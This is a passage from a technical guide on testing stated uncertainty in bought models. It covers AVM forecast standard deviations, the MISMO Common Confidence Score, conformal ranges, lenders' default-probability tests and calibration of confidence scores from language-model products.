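2. Draw a range around each value, using that home's own FSD. For a home valued at $400,000 with an FSD of 8%, the range is $368,000 to $432,000.
3. Count how many sale prices fall inside their ranges.
4. Repeat with ranges of 1.28 and 1.65 times the FSD.

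If the FSDs are right, the ranges should contain about 68%, 80% and 90% of the sale prices. The table shows what a lender would expect from 1,000 valuations with a stated FSD of 8%, and what it would find if the true spread were 10.7%.

| Range | Width | Sales inside if the FSD is right | Sales inside if the true spread is 10.7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 FSD | ±8% | 683 | 545 |
| 1.28 FSD | ±10.2% | 799 | 661 |
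| 1.65 FSD | ±13.2% | 901 | 783 |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the FSD were right, the number of sales within one FSD would have a standard deviation of about 15, and 545 is more than nine standard deviations below the expected number. Even 100 sales would usually give the lender good reason to doubt the FSD.

Combining homes with different FSDs into one figure, which Gordon likes about the test, can hide errors. Suppose half of 1,000 homes have a stated FSD of 5% and half have 15%, while the true spread is 8.5% for all of them. About 222 sale prices fall inside the narrow ranges and 461 inside the wide ones. The total is 683, the number expected if the FSDs were accurate, even though the lender can't use them to judge which values to trust. A lender should therefore count the sale prices that fall inside their ranges separately for low, medium and high FSDs.

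The same problem affects scores that cover a band of FSDs. Freddie Mac's AVM gave a "High" score to values with an FSD of 13% or less, "Medium" up to 20%, and "Low" above that. Gordon suggests checking that at least 68% of the "High" values are within 13% of the sale price. But if the stated FSDs in that band were all 8% and the true spread was 12%, about 72% would be within 13%, and the AVM would pass. A lender that can get the individual FSDs should test those instead.

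Gordon asks only that *at least* 68% of prices fall within one FSD. An AVM that stated an FSD of 30% for every home would easily meet that standard, but its ranges would be useless for deciding which homes need an appraisal. So the lender should also check how wide the ranges are, and treat a result far above 68% as a fault.

A low count can also mean that the AVM's values are too high or too low on average. If they are 5% too high and the spread is 8%, as stated, only about 594 of 1,000 sale prices fall within one FSD. Of the rest, 354 are below their ranges and only 52 are above, which reveals the bias. Without it, about 159 would fall on each side. A lender loses money mainly on homes worth less than the AVM's value, so it should always count the two sides separately.

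The test also has to calculate every percentage from the same base. If an AVM values a home at $360,000 and it sells for $400,000, the error is 10% of the price but about 11% of the AVM's value. The difference is small for most homes, but it can change whether a sale near the edge of a range counts as inside. Gordon calls his test approximate for a related reason.

### When errors don't follow a normal curve

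A lender can convert an FSD into the chance that the value is within 10% of the sale price:

chance = 2Φ(10% / FSD) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. For an FSD of 8%, z is 10/8 = 1.25 and the chance is 79%. For the true spread of 10.7%, the chance is 65%.

| FSD | Chance of being within 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 95% |
| 8% | 79% |
| 10% | 68% |
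| 13% | 56% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 38% |

By this conversion, a value at the edge of Freddie Mac's "High" band had only slightly more than a 50% chance of being within 10% of the price.

The 68%, 80% and 90% targets also assume that errors follow a normal curve, which they may not. Most homes in an area may be easy to value, while a few have a flooded basement or an illegal extension that the AVM can't detect. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5% for 90% of homes and 20% for the other 10%, and the AVM can't distinguish the two groups. The overall standard deviation is about 8%, so an FSD of 8% is right. But because most of the errors are small, 83% of sale prices fall within one FSD, and a lender expecting 68% would conclude that the vendor was too cautious.

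The same FSD understates how often large errors occur. About 1.6% of these homes are worth at least 20% less than the AVM's value, compared with 0.6% under a normal curve. Gordon also mentions a range of two FSDs, which should contain 95% of prices, but this wouldn't reveal the problem either, because in this example it contains 96%. The lender would have to count the homes that sold for at least 20% less than the AVM's value and compare that number with the number the FSDs imply. Such cases are rare, so this takes many more sales than the ordinary test.

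Wrong sales records can also produce large errors, which strongly affect a standard deviation. If an AVM's true spread is 8% but 1% of the records are wrong and produce errors of 50%, the measured spread is 9.4%. The same bad records would change a coverage count by at most one percentage point, so a lender that doubts its sales data should rely on the count instead of calculating the spread directly.

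### From the FSD to a common score

Vendors have never agreed on one way to estimate the spread of an AVM's errors. In *Uncertainty in automated valuation models* (2020), Krause, Martin and Fix compare ranges derived from the model itself with ranges derived from its past errors, and describe both the methods and the terms as highly unstandardised. European vendors have, however, agreed that a confidence measure must translate reliably into a forecast standard deviation (FSD). The European AVM Alliance requires this in its *European Standards for Statistical Valuation Methods for Residential Properties* (2022), and asks vendors to document the conversion.

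In a 2023 letter to US regulators, Kennedy, who runs AVMetrics, argued that the FSD had failed as a common standard, partly because many people found it hard to understand. He proposed a "universal confidence score" based on P10, the share of an AVM's values within 10% of the benchmark. In the simplest version, a vendor would calculate its P10 for a ZIP code or metropolitan area from the last six months of sales and give every home there that score. Kennedy thinks 200 to 300 sales would be enough. With 250 sales and a P10 of 80%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The larger problem is that an ordinary house and a converted church in the same ZIP code would get the same score, although Kennedy suggests dividing homes by type or size where there are enough sales.

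The industry adopted a similar idea. The mortgage standards body MISMO developed the Common Confidence Score (CCS), the probability that an AVM's value is within 10% of market value. MISMO (2026) announced in April that the score had reached "recommendation status", the final step for a MISMO standard. Six vendors had implemented it: Clear Capital, Consolidated Analytics, Cotality, ICE, Quantarium and Veros. Employees of two of these vendors and one employee of the bank JPMorganChase helped lead the group that wrote the standard.

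The final status shows that companies had put the score into use, not that the scores are accurate. Appraisal Institute's *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026) points out that the CCS doesn't change any vendor's data, methods or accuracy, and can't make up for a lack of recent sales in rural areas or for unusual homes. The institute represents appraisers, who compete with AVMs for work, but vendors agree on the main point. Veros tells users to check that a vendor's CCS meets the definition before they rely on it.

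A shared definition could even reward overconfidence. Suppose two vendors value the same 1,000 homes, and each is within 10% of the price for 750 of them. One correctly gives every home a CCS of 75%, and the other gives every home 85%. A lender that accepts only scores above 80% will take all its valuations from the vendor with the inflated scores. Vendors had less to gain from high scores when each used its own scale, because lenders couldn't compare them as easily.

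The CCS is easier to test than the FSD because it is already a probability. If 600 valuations have an average CCS of 85%, about 510 should be within 10% of the sale price, whatever the shape of the errors. The lender can draw a reliability diagram or run an equivalence test, as for any other stated probability. There doesn't seem to be a published test of the CCS yet.

Such a test needs a stand-in for market value, which nobody observes directly. Sale prices are noisy, as appraisals are, because the same home might sell for somewhat more or less depending on who bids. Suppose an AVM's errors relative to market value have a standard deviation of 7%, so that a CCS of 85% is right, and sale prices vary around market value with a standard deviation of 5%. Relative to sale prices, the AVM's errors then have a standard deviation of √(7² + 5²) = 8.6%, and only 75% of its values are within 10%. The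 vendor and lender should agree in advance that the claim refers to sale prices, because otherwise the vendor could defend the score as right when the lender finds it ten points too high. The European AVM Alliance explains that the industry most often quotes the share of values within 20%, because this allows a 10% margin for the AVM and 10% for the benchmark.

The CCS also contains less information than an accurate FSD about the errors that cost lenders the most. Clear Capital notes that P10 ignores how far off the worst values are, and so does the CCS. In the example with the flooded basements, 90% of the values are within 10% of the price, and 1.6% of homes are worth at least 20% less than the AVM's value. A lender that saw a CCS of 90% and assumed a normal curve would expect only about 0.05% of homes to fall that far short. The CCS also treats a value that is 15% too low the same as one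 that is 15% too high, which suits an investor comparing vendors better than a lender worried about collateral. Lenders that now receive both numbers should probably keep both.

### What the US rule leaves to lenders

Since 1 October 2025, a federal rule has required US mortgage lenders, and firms that turn mortgages into securities, to control the quality of the AVMs they use to value a borrower's main home. Under Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), they must have policies and control systems designed to:

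- make sure that the AVM's estimates deserve a high level of confidence
- stop anyone from manipulating the data
- keep conflicts of interest out of the process as far as possible
- test and review randomly chosen valuations
- comply with nondiscrimination laws

The rule covers decisions such as whether to grant a mortgage or increase a home equity line of credit, but not the use of an AVM only to monitor existing loans.

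The six agencies that wrote the rule deliberately left the method open so that each institution could suit its controls to its size and risks. A lender therefore has to choose its own sample size, benchmark and tolerance. It could meet the random-testing requirement by measuring how accurate the AVM's values are, without checking whether the stated error ranges are right.

Some commenters wanted the rule to apply to vendors because lenders have no control over how vendors build AVMs. The agencies replied that the underlying law applies to lenders and issuers, and that vendors could help them comply. Under banking regulators' existing guidance, a bank remains responsible for work it outsources.

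MISMO presents the CCS as a way to support compliance. When it released the standard in August 2025, it said the guidance encouraged "preventive self-regulation" ahead of future enforcement and promoted consistent testing of the scores. But to test the scores, a lender has to compare them with outcomes, not just store a CCS with each valuation.

### Can lenders do this alone?

Kennedy doubts that most lenders can test AVMs themselves, and he thought the agencies underestimated the work involved. They estimated that a small institution would need 40 hours over three years to set up its policies and controls, plus 5 hours a year. He thought 100 to 400 hours a year was more realistic, but his figure is for rigorous tests of whether an AVM discriminates, which require a large database and regular regression analyses. A coverage test alone would take less work.

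Many lenders can run a basic coverage test in a spreadsheet. A lender that finances 300 home purchases a year can get an AVM value and an FSD for each home before the sale and compare them with the contract price. With 300 sales, the share of prices within one FSD of the AVM value has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 68% from the 55% in the earlier example. The lender does have to keep asking prices from making the result look better than it should, because they help AVMs value homes that are for sale.

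Kennedy's argument is much stronger for the detailed results that a lender needs. If 30 of the 300 homes have an FSD above 12%, the margin of error for that group is about 17 points. The lender couldn't tell whether the vendor's ranges are accurate for homes that are hard to value, where they matter most. It would have even less data for each county or price range. AVMetrics can break its results down this way because it tests on hundreds of thousands of sales each quarter.

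Clear Capital's *Test up to 100,000 ClearAVMs against your own valuations* is a free service for lenders. The lender gathers its own benchmark values, Clear Capital values the same homes, and the lender can review how the results correlate with Clear Capital's confidence score. This could save the lender a lot of money, but the lender should withhold its benchmark values until it has the AVM's valuations. A correlation shows only how well the scores rank the homes, not whether the scores are calibrated.

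### Shared testing and certification

The agencies acknowledged that standard-setting bodies and outside testers could help lenders comply. Shared testing makes sense because hundreds of lenders buy the same few AVMs and would otherwise pay for similar tests. It also allows a fairer comparison between vendors. Kennedy notes that vendors' figures can't be compared if they are calculated on different sets of homes, even with the same formula.

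He would also have a third party certify AVMs, so that a small lender could "simply shop for a certified AVM". A certificate might cover only certain areas, price ranges or types of property, or only values whose universal score is above 70. Riskier uses could require a score above 80.

AVMetrics would be well placed to sell such certificates. The trade publication Appraisal Buzz calls it the market leader in third-party testing of AVMs for lenders. Since its clients include lenders and almost all US AVM developers, it would often be judging companies that pay it. A vendor prefers a test it is likely to pass, and a certifier that fails too many vendors could lose their business. Lenders should therefore know who pays for a certificate and what happens when an AVM fails, though none of this shows that AVMetrics' tests are biased.

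Kennedy chaired an industry task force that recognised part of this problem. According to his letter, the task force's first report warned against relying on vendors' own figures and on "a few independent testing firms that operate without standards". The report called for industry-wide standards and centralised testing.

If a certificate covers every value that the vendor scores above 70, the vendor can also bring more values under it by raising its scores. To prevent this, the certifier would have to check regularly that values scored at 70 are within 10% of the sale price 70% of the time. It might as well publish the counts from those checks, which would be more useful to lenders than a pass or fail. A lender that needs 85% of values to be that close could see whether the AVM achieves this, and for which kinds of home.

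Shared testing with published counts therefore seems a better aim than certification alone. Lenders should have a say in the test design, ideally through a body that neither vendors nor testing firms control. Each lender would still need a small test of its own, because a correct national result may not apply to a lender that specialises in farmhouses. Hospitals found the same problem with the sepsis model.

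### Conformal ranges

Conformal prediction is a way to build ranges with a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on a normal curve. It needs only past values and prices, so it works with any AVM. To build a 90% range:

1. Take 999 recent sales that played no part in building the AVM, and calculate the size of its percentage error on each, relative to its own value.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and find the 900th. Suppose it is 14%.
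3. Give each new home a range of 14% either side of the AVM's value.

If a new home is like the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, and so inside the range. The technical condition, called exchangeability, is that the order of the sales carries no information.

The guarantee holds only on average over all homes. Suppose half the homes are in the suburbs, where errors have a standard deviation of 5%, and half are in the old town, where the standard deviation is 10%. A range of 13% either side of the estimate contains about 90% of sale prices overall, but 99% in the suburbs and 81% in the old town. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible kind of home unless its ranges are infinitely wide.

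Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction*, studied this problem with 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. Ordinary conformal ranges were too wide in some parts of the city and too narrow in others. The researchers tried calculating the ranges separately for each city district, and also tried giving more weight to sales near the home being valued. In one version, a sale's weight fell by half at a distance of 800 metres. Weighting by distance made the share of prices inside the ranges more even across the city.

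Local ranges require enough local sales, though. Hjort and colleagues used a third of their data to set the ranges, which averaged nearly 600 sales per district. A rural county might have 20 sales in a year, too few to estimate the 90th percentile of the errors reliably. They also split the sales at random, regardless of date, so their test doesn't show how well the ranges would hold up if the market changed direction after the lender calculated them. In a falling market, the guarantee fails because new sales no longer resemble the old ones.

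It can also fail when someone uses the AVM's values to decide which homes to keep. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) describes an experiment that kept only homes with high predicted prices, where ordinary conformal ranges that should have missed 10% of the true prices missed far more. A lender makes a similar selection when it approves a loan only if the AVM's value is high enough to support it. Values that are too high by chance are more likely to pass. FSDs and CCSs can have the same problem, so the lender should run its coverage test separately on the homes whose values it would have accepted.

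## Tests for default probabilities in lending

Many mortgage lenders buy credit scores from outside firms to judge how likely a borrower is to stop paying. They can test the scores on their own loans, but they have to wait a year or more for the outcomes, and one recession can make many borrowers default at once.

### From a credit score to a default rate

A credit score usually ranks borrowers without stating a probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period, usually a year. The definition of a credit score in eCFR's *§ 1254.2 Definitions*, a US housing-finance rule, covers both numbers and categories. A vendor would struggle to attach one PD to each score because it sells the same score to many lenders. Borrowers who score 700 may default more often on credit cards than on mortgages, and a lender that checks incomes carefully may see fewer defaults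 at that score than one that doesn't.

A lender can find the default rates for its own loans in four steps:

1. Take all the loans that were not in default on a past date, with the scores the borrowers had on that date.
2. Sort them into score bands that are wide enough to contain a few dozen defaults each.
3. Divide the number of loans in each band that defaulted within 12 months by the number at the start.
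4. Test the resulting table on loans from a later year.

| Score | Loans at the start | Defaults within a year | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600–639 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| 640–679 | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| 680–719 | 3,000 | 60 | 2% |
| 720–759 | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |

In this example, the odds of repayment roughly double from one band to the next, from about 12 to 1 in the lowest band to 99 to 1 in the highest. The lender could therefore fit a logistic regression to get a separate PD for each score. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects banks that convert scores this way to justify the conversion and keep borrowers in the same order (ECB guide to internal models, 2026). Under the guide, they should also pay particular attention to score ranges with few defaults, where the fitted curve is least certain.

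The choice of which borrowers to count can change the default rate. Under the ECB's approach, a borrower who repays early stays in the count. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers repay early and 18 of the others default, the default rate is 1.8% (18 of 1,000), not 2% (18 of 900). The table describes only borrowers the lender accepted, so extending it to rejected applicants requires reject inference, which estimates how those applicants would have performed if accepted.

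### The binomial and Jeffreys tests

For example, a lender has 1,000 loans in one grade, meaning a group of borrowers with the same probability of default (PD). The stated PD is 2%, so the lender expects 20 defaults in the coming year, but 30 borrowers default.

The binomial test calculates how often at least that many defaults would occur if the PD were right and borrowers defaulted independently. With N loans and D defaults, the p-value is

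P(X ≥ D) = sum over k from D to N of C(N, k) × PD^k × (1 − PD)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of N. For 30 defaults this gives about 2%. That is below the usual limit of 5%, so the lender rejects the stated PD. It would do the same for any number of defaults from 29 upwards.

The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) ask banks that use their own models to set capital requirements to report a variant called the Jeffreys test. Its p-value is

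F(PD; D + ½, N − D + ½),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include. The test starts from a standard assumption about the true default rate, called the Jeffreys prior, and updates it with the data. The p-value is then the probability that the true default rate is no higher than the stated PD. For 30 defaults it is about 1.6%.

The two tests usually agree in large grades, although the Jeffreys test is slightly stricter and would already reject the PD at 28 defaults. They can differ much more in small, safe grades. If one of 50 borrowers with a stated PD of 0.1% defaults, the p-value is 4.9% in the binomial test and 0.8% in the Jeffreys test.

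Banks run the Jeffreys test on every grade and on the whole portfolio. If ten independent grades all have correct default probabilities, there is still a 40% chance that at least one fails, so a single failure is weak evidence of miscalibration.

A buyer should also check which PD it is testing. The ECB's instructions use the final PD, which includes regulatory minimums and any margin the bank has added for caution. Suppose a bank raised its best estimate from 2% to 2.5%. If the true default rate were 2.5%, 30 or more defaults would occur about 18% of the time, so the PD would pass. To check the vendor's own estimate, the lender has to test it without these additions.

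### A test in one direction

The null hypothesis of the Jeffreys test is that the stated PD is higher than the true one, so the test can reject a PD only for being too low. If two of the 1,000 borrowers defaulted, the p-value would be close to 1, even though the stated PD of 2% was obviously too high. This suits a supervisor worried about banks holding too little capital, but a lender also needs a test for PDs that are too high.

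A pass doesn't prove that the PD is high enough. *Proving prediction prudence* (Tasche, 2020) proposes also testing the opposite null hypothesis, that the stated PD is no higher than the true one. The PD then passes only if the data show that it is high enough, much as in an equivalence test. For the 1,000 loans, it would take 12 or fewer defaults to show that the true PD is below 2%. With 13 to 28 defaults, the binomial test can't show whether the true PD is above or below 2%.

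Tasche also recommends weighting the loans by their size. If 20 of the 1,000 borrowers default, the count is as expected. But if the average loan is $20,000 and the defaulted loans average $50,000, 5% of the money is in default. Tasche would raise an alarm if either the weighted or the unweighted test suggested that the PD was too low, but would call the PD prudent only if both tests supported that.

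### When borrowers share the same economy

All of these p-values assume that borrowers default independently of one another, but in a recession many borrowers can lose their jobs in the same year.

The one-factor model is a common way to allow for this. It gives each borrower a financial strength with two parts:

strength = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × ε

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The asset correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the strengths of any two borrowers. A borrower defaults if its strength is below Φ⁻¹(PD), the point on that curve below which a draw falls with probability PD. For a PD of 2%, that point is −2.054.

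In a year with a given M, only the borrowers' own luck still varies, so they default independently with probability

p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)).

With an asset correlation of 5%, the calculation for a bad year is:

1. M is below −1.645 in one year out of 20.
2. At that point, the numerator is −2.054 + 0.2236 × 1.645 = −1.686.
3. Dividing by √0.95, or 0.9747, gives −1.730.
4. About 4.2% of a normal curve lies below −1.730.

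So even if the PD of 2% is exactly right, the underlying default rate will be above 4.2% in one year in 20. Chance adds further variation in a grade of 1,000 loans, and 30 or more borrowers would default in about 18% of years. Thirty defaults therefore don't give the lender a good reason to reject the PD. It would need about 44 defaults to do so, rather than 29.

The answer depends heavily on the asset correlation:

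| Asset correlation | Underlying default rate exceeded one year in 20 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% (the rate never varies) |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 4.2% |
| 15% | 6.2% |

A vendor could excuse almost any bad result by assuming a high enough correlation between defaults, so the buyer and vendor should agree on a value before the test. They can't estimate it precisely from a few years of defaults, because precision depends more on the number of years than on the number of loans.

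Allowing for correlation also makes a wrong PD much harder to detect. If the true PD is 3%, the binomial test with a limit of 29 defaults rejects the stated 2% about 60% of the time when borrowers default independently. With a correlation of 5% and a limit of 44 defaults, the lender would reject it only about 18% of the time.

More loans from the same year add little information about the long-run PD, because all the loans in one year share the same economy and so form a single cluster. An asset correlation of 5% means a correlation of only about 0.0066 between defaults, but it applies to every pair of loans in the cluster. By the formula for effective sample size, 1,000 loans provide as much information as about 130 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to no more than about 150 (1/0.0066).

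More years of data help. Averaging ten independent years would reduce the standard deviation of the grade's default rate from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.4. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because a bad year often follows another bad one.

A lender can still learn something from one year by comparing grades. If three grades have PDs of 1%, 2% and 4%, their expected default rates in a bad year, with the economic factor M at −1, would be about 1.5%, 3.0% and 5.9%. If the lender sees 1%, 3% and 4% instead, the economy is a poor explanation for the middle grade's extra defaults, because the other two grades defaulted at their predicted rates. The economy could still have affected the middle grade more, for example if most of its borrowers worked for the same employer.

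### This year's risk or the average over a cycle

A point-in-time PD describes the coming year, while a through-the-cycle PD is an average over good and bad years. A lender that prices one-year loans mainly needs a point-in-time PD. Banks that use their own models to set capital need a through-the-cycle PD, because EU law requires them to estimate PDs from long-run averages of one-year default rates, as the ECB explains.

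The same result can be consistent with one claim but not the other. Suppose 1.5% of the borrowers in a grade default in a good year and 3.5% in a bad year, and one year in four is bad. The long-run average is 0.75 × 1.5% + 0.25 × 3.5% = 2%. The table shows two possible results for 1,000 loans, assuming borrowers default independently given the type of year.

| Result | If 2% is the PD for this year | If 2% is the long-run average |
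| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 defaults in a bad year | Fails: 20 expected, and a 2% chance of 30 or more | Passes: 35 expected |
| 25 defaults in a good year | Passes: 20 expected, and a 15% chance of 25 or more | Fails: 15 expected, and a 1% chance of 25 or more |

Even a PD for current conditions is a forecast, so an unexpected recession can make it too low. The lender and the vendor should decide in advance whether that counts as a failure, and a lender that wants protection against recessions should insist that it does.

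If the vendor doesn't explain which kind of PD it supplies, the lender may be able to tell from how borrowers' grades and default rates changed in past downturns. In a recession, a point-in-time system moves many borrowers to worse grades, while the default rate within each grade stays fairly steady. Under a through-the-cycle system, most borrowers keep their grades and the default rate within each grade rises. The ECB expects banks to understand how external scores behave in a downturn before building those scores into their own ratings.

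Checking a long-run average requires a representative mix of years. The ECB wants banks to use at least the five most recent years, and to compare the share of bad years in their data with the share over about 20 years. If the lender in the example had data from only five good years, it would measure a default rate of 1.5% and would have to raise it to 2%. The ECB also considers it best practice to compare the result with an average over years starting between January 2008 and December 2018, which include the financial crisis.

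The ECB doesn't accept the lack of a statistically significant difference between a PD and the long-run default rate as proof that the PD is unbiased. If the PDs of several neighbouring grades are all slightly lower than their long-run default rates, the ECB treats this as a systematic deviation, even if no single gap is significant.

### Grades with few or no defaults

Some loans, such as those to large companies or banks, default so rarely that a lender may go years without seeing a default. For such loans, Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche developed a way to calculate the highest default probability compatible with the data.

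Suppose a lender has 500 borrowers in grade A, 300 in B and 200 in C, with A the safest, and nobody defaults in a year. The method assumes that the ranking is right, so the PD of A can't be higher than that of B or C. The highest possible PD for A is therefore the one that all three grades would share. With 95% confidence, it solves

(1 − PD)^1,000 = 0.05,

which gives 0.30%, the same limit as for 1,000 invoice fields without an error. For B, the lender uses the 500 borrowers in B and C, and for C only the 200 in that grade.

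| Grade | Borrowers used | Upper bound, 50% confidence | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| B | 500 | 0.14% | 0.60% |
| C | 200 | 0.35% | 1.49% |

The method also works when there are a few defaults. The lender finds the PD that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many defaults or fewer. One default in grade C would raise the 95% bound for grade A from 0.30% to 0.47%.

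The bounds depend heavily on the confidence level, and the data can't be used to determine which level is right. The bounds for A and B also depend on the ranking, which the lender can't check without defaults. If borrowers are exposed to the same economy, one year without defaults is weaker evidence that they are safe. With an asset correlation of 5%, the 95% bound for A rises to about 0.55%.

An upper bound helps a lender price cautiously, but it doesn't verify a vendor's PD. If the vendor states 0.1% for grade A, the data are compatible with that figure and with one three times as high. The lender can look for more evidence in data from other lenders. The ECB asks banks to do this, especially for portfolios with few defaults, and to compare outside default rates with their own, because another lender's borrowers may carry different risks.

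### Waiting a year for the outcomes

While waiting to see which borrowers default, the lender should keep tracking those who move to a different grade or product. The ECB requires banks to count defaults after such a move, because a grade could otherwise look safer than it was.

A lender that starts a new group of borrowers every month gets a new result each month after the first year. But groups that start a month apart share 11 months of economic conditions, so 12 monthly results are far from 12 independent tests.

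Missed payments can give an earlier warning. If 5% of borrowers in a grade fall a month behind within their first six months in a typical year, and 9% do this year, the lender has a reason to look more closely. It can't treat these borrowers as defaults, because many of them will catch up. The link between late payments and defaults can also change, for example if the lender starts offering payment breaks.

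### What the rules require for bought models

In 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or methods, but they still consider it important for the bank or an outside party to validate the product. They also describe it as sound practice to monitor a vendor's model and compare its outputs with outcomes. A bank can use the results to adjust the model's output.

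SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. A lender that wants a vendor to grant it the right to run tests therefore can't cite the guidance as a legal requirement.

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI models other than generative or agentic AI. It therefore applies to a conventional credit score but not to a language model that summarises a borrower's bank statements. The agencies leave banks to decide on suitable controls for such tools. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

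The ECB expects more from banks that use bought models to calculate their capital requirements. Their contracts with vendors shouldn't hinder validation, and they should have the information they need to test the model on their own portfolio. The firm that developed a rating system for a bank shouldn't also validate it. If several banks share a model and it works badly at one of them, that bank should be able to start the process of changing it, even if the model works well for the others.

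In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has a binding rule for lenders that get scoring systems from someone else. A lender that can't validate the system on its own credit experience during development must do so once it has enough, according to the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. If the system fails validation, it no longer qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" for that lender, even if it works for others.

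A lender may still use a system that fails to qualify, but with tighter limits on how it considers an applicant's age. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the US consumer finance regulator's official interpretation, explains that only a qualifying system may use age as a predictive factor, and even that system may not count an older applicant's age against them. Other systems may consider age only to assess a relevant aspect of creditworthiness.

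The CFPB doesn't specify how often lenders must repeat the validation. It suggests calculating the delinquency rate for each score band, or checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the original validation. The lender can use the first check to update its table of default rates. The second needs no outcomes, so the lender can use it to detect a change in its applicants before the year is over, but not to check whether the PDs are right.

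## Confidence from language-model products

Buyers of language-model products often can't say exactly what event a confidence score refers to, as a lender can with a default probability. The event depends on how the vendor produces the score, and each method fails differently.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A vendor can build a confidence score from these probabilities. Interfaces usually return them as natural logarithms, as Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains, so 0 means a probability of 100% and −0.105 means 90%.

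A vendor can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any interface, because the number is part of the text output. The prompt determines what the number refers to. A prompt such as "What is the chance that a clerk would accept this value?" defines a specific event, unlike "How confident are you?"

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers give the same total, the score is 80%. This requires several paid calls per case, answers that can vary between calls, and a rule for deciding which answers count as the same.

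A vendor can also use a separate model to score the output. If the vendor trained that model on labelled outputs, the score refers to whatever the labels recorded. If the vendor only prompts another language model to rate the output, the score has the same weaknesses as a confidence number stated by the original model.

| Source of the score | Event it refers to | What the interface must provide | Common failure |
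| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | The model writes this exact text | Token probabilities | Depends on wording and length |
| Stated number | Whatever the prompt defines, if anything | Text only | Too high on hard cases, often a round number |
| Repeated answers | The model gives this answer again | Several calls that can differ | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Separate scoring model | The event in its training labels or prompt | The output, and usually the input | Approves convincing wrong answers |

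### A likely text is not the same as a likely truth

Suppose an invoice is due on 3 March 2026, and the software asks a model for the due date. The model has these probabilities of writing each answer:

| Answer | Probability | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March 2026 | 40% | Yes |
| March 3, 2026 | 30% | Yes |
| 2026-03-03 | 22% | Yes |
| 13 March 2026 | 8% | No |

The first answer's exact wording has a probability of 40%, but the model has a 92% chance of giving the right date in some form. A firm that used the 40% as the answer's confidence score would needlessly send the field to a clerk. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings is easy for a date, but a free-text answer has too many wordings to list. The total can be estimated by having the model answer repeatedly, if the software can identify which answers mean the same thing.

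Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 95%, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.95⁴ = 81%, and a twelve-token sentence giving the same date has 54%. Some scores average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives 95% in both cases, but that 95% isn't the probability of any event.

Even the 92% measures only how strongly the model favours a date. If the model confuses the invoice date with the due date, it might give the wrong date 99% of the time, in various wordings. The firm still needs labelled invoices to find out how often dates with a total of 92% are right.

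There is some evidence that these totals can be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, which haven't had the training that turns them into assistants, are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers to open-ended questions. But most commercial products use models that have had further training, so a buyer can't assume that the result applies to those products.

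When a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities of its final answer can be misleadingly high. Suppose the reasoning leads to 3 March in 60% of runs and to 13 March in the rest, and the model then copies its conclusion with a probability of 99%. The token probabilities of the final answer would suggest near certainty in every run. Asking the same question many times would show that the model answers 3 March only about 60% of the time.

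### What recent tests found

Most recent studies measure stated confidence, which researchers can collect from any model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

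One of the six sets, LifeEval, asks a model to predict a person's age at death and state the chance that the prediction is within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers could calculate the true chance from official US life tables. On the hardest questions, where the prediction had to be within a year, the models stated 34% on average, but the true chance was 10%.

The models also tended to give round numbers as scores. The six without extended reasoning ("chat" models) did so in 91% of their LifeEval answers, and the five reasoning models in 61%. A firm should check which scores its product returns before it picks a threshold, because if the scores jump from 95% to 99%, thresholds of 96% and 98% have the same effect.

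ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them nearly impossible to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, though.

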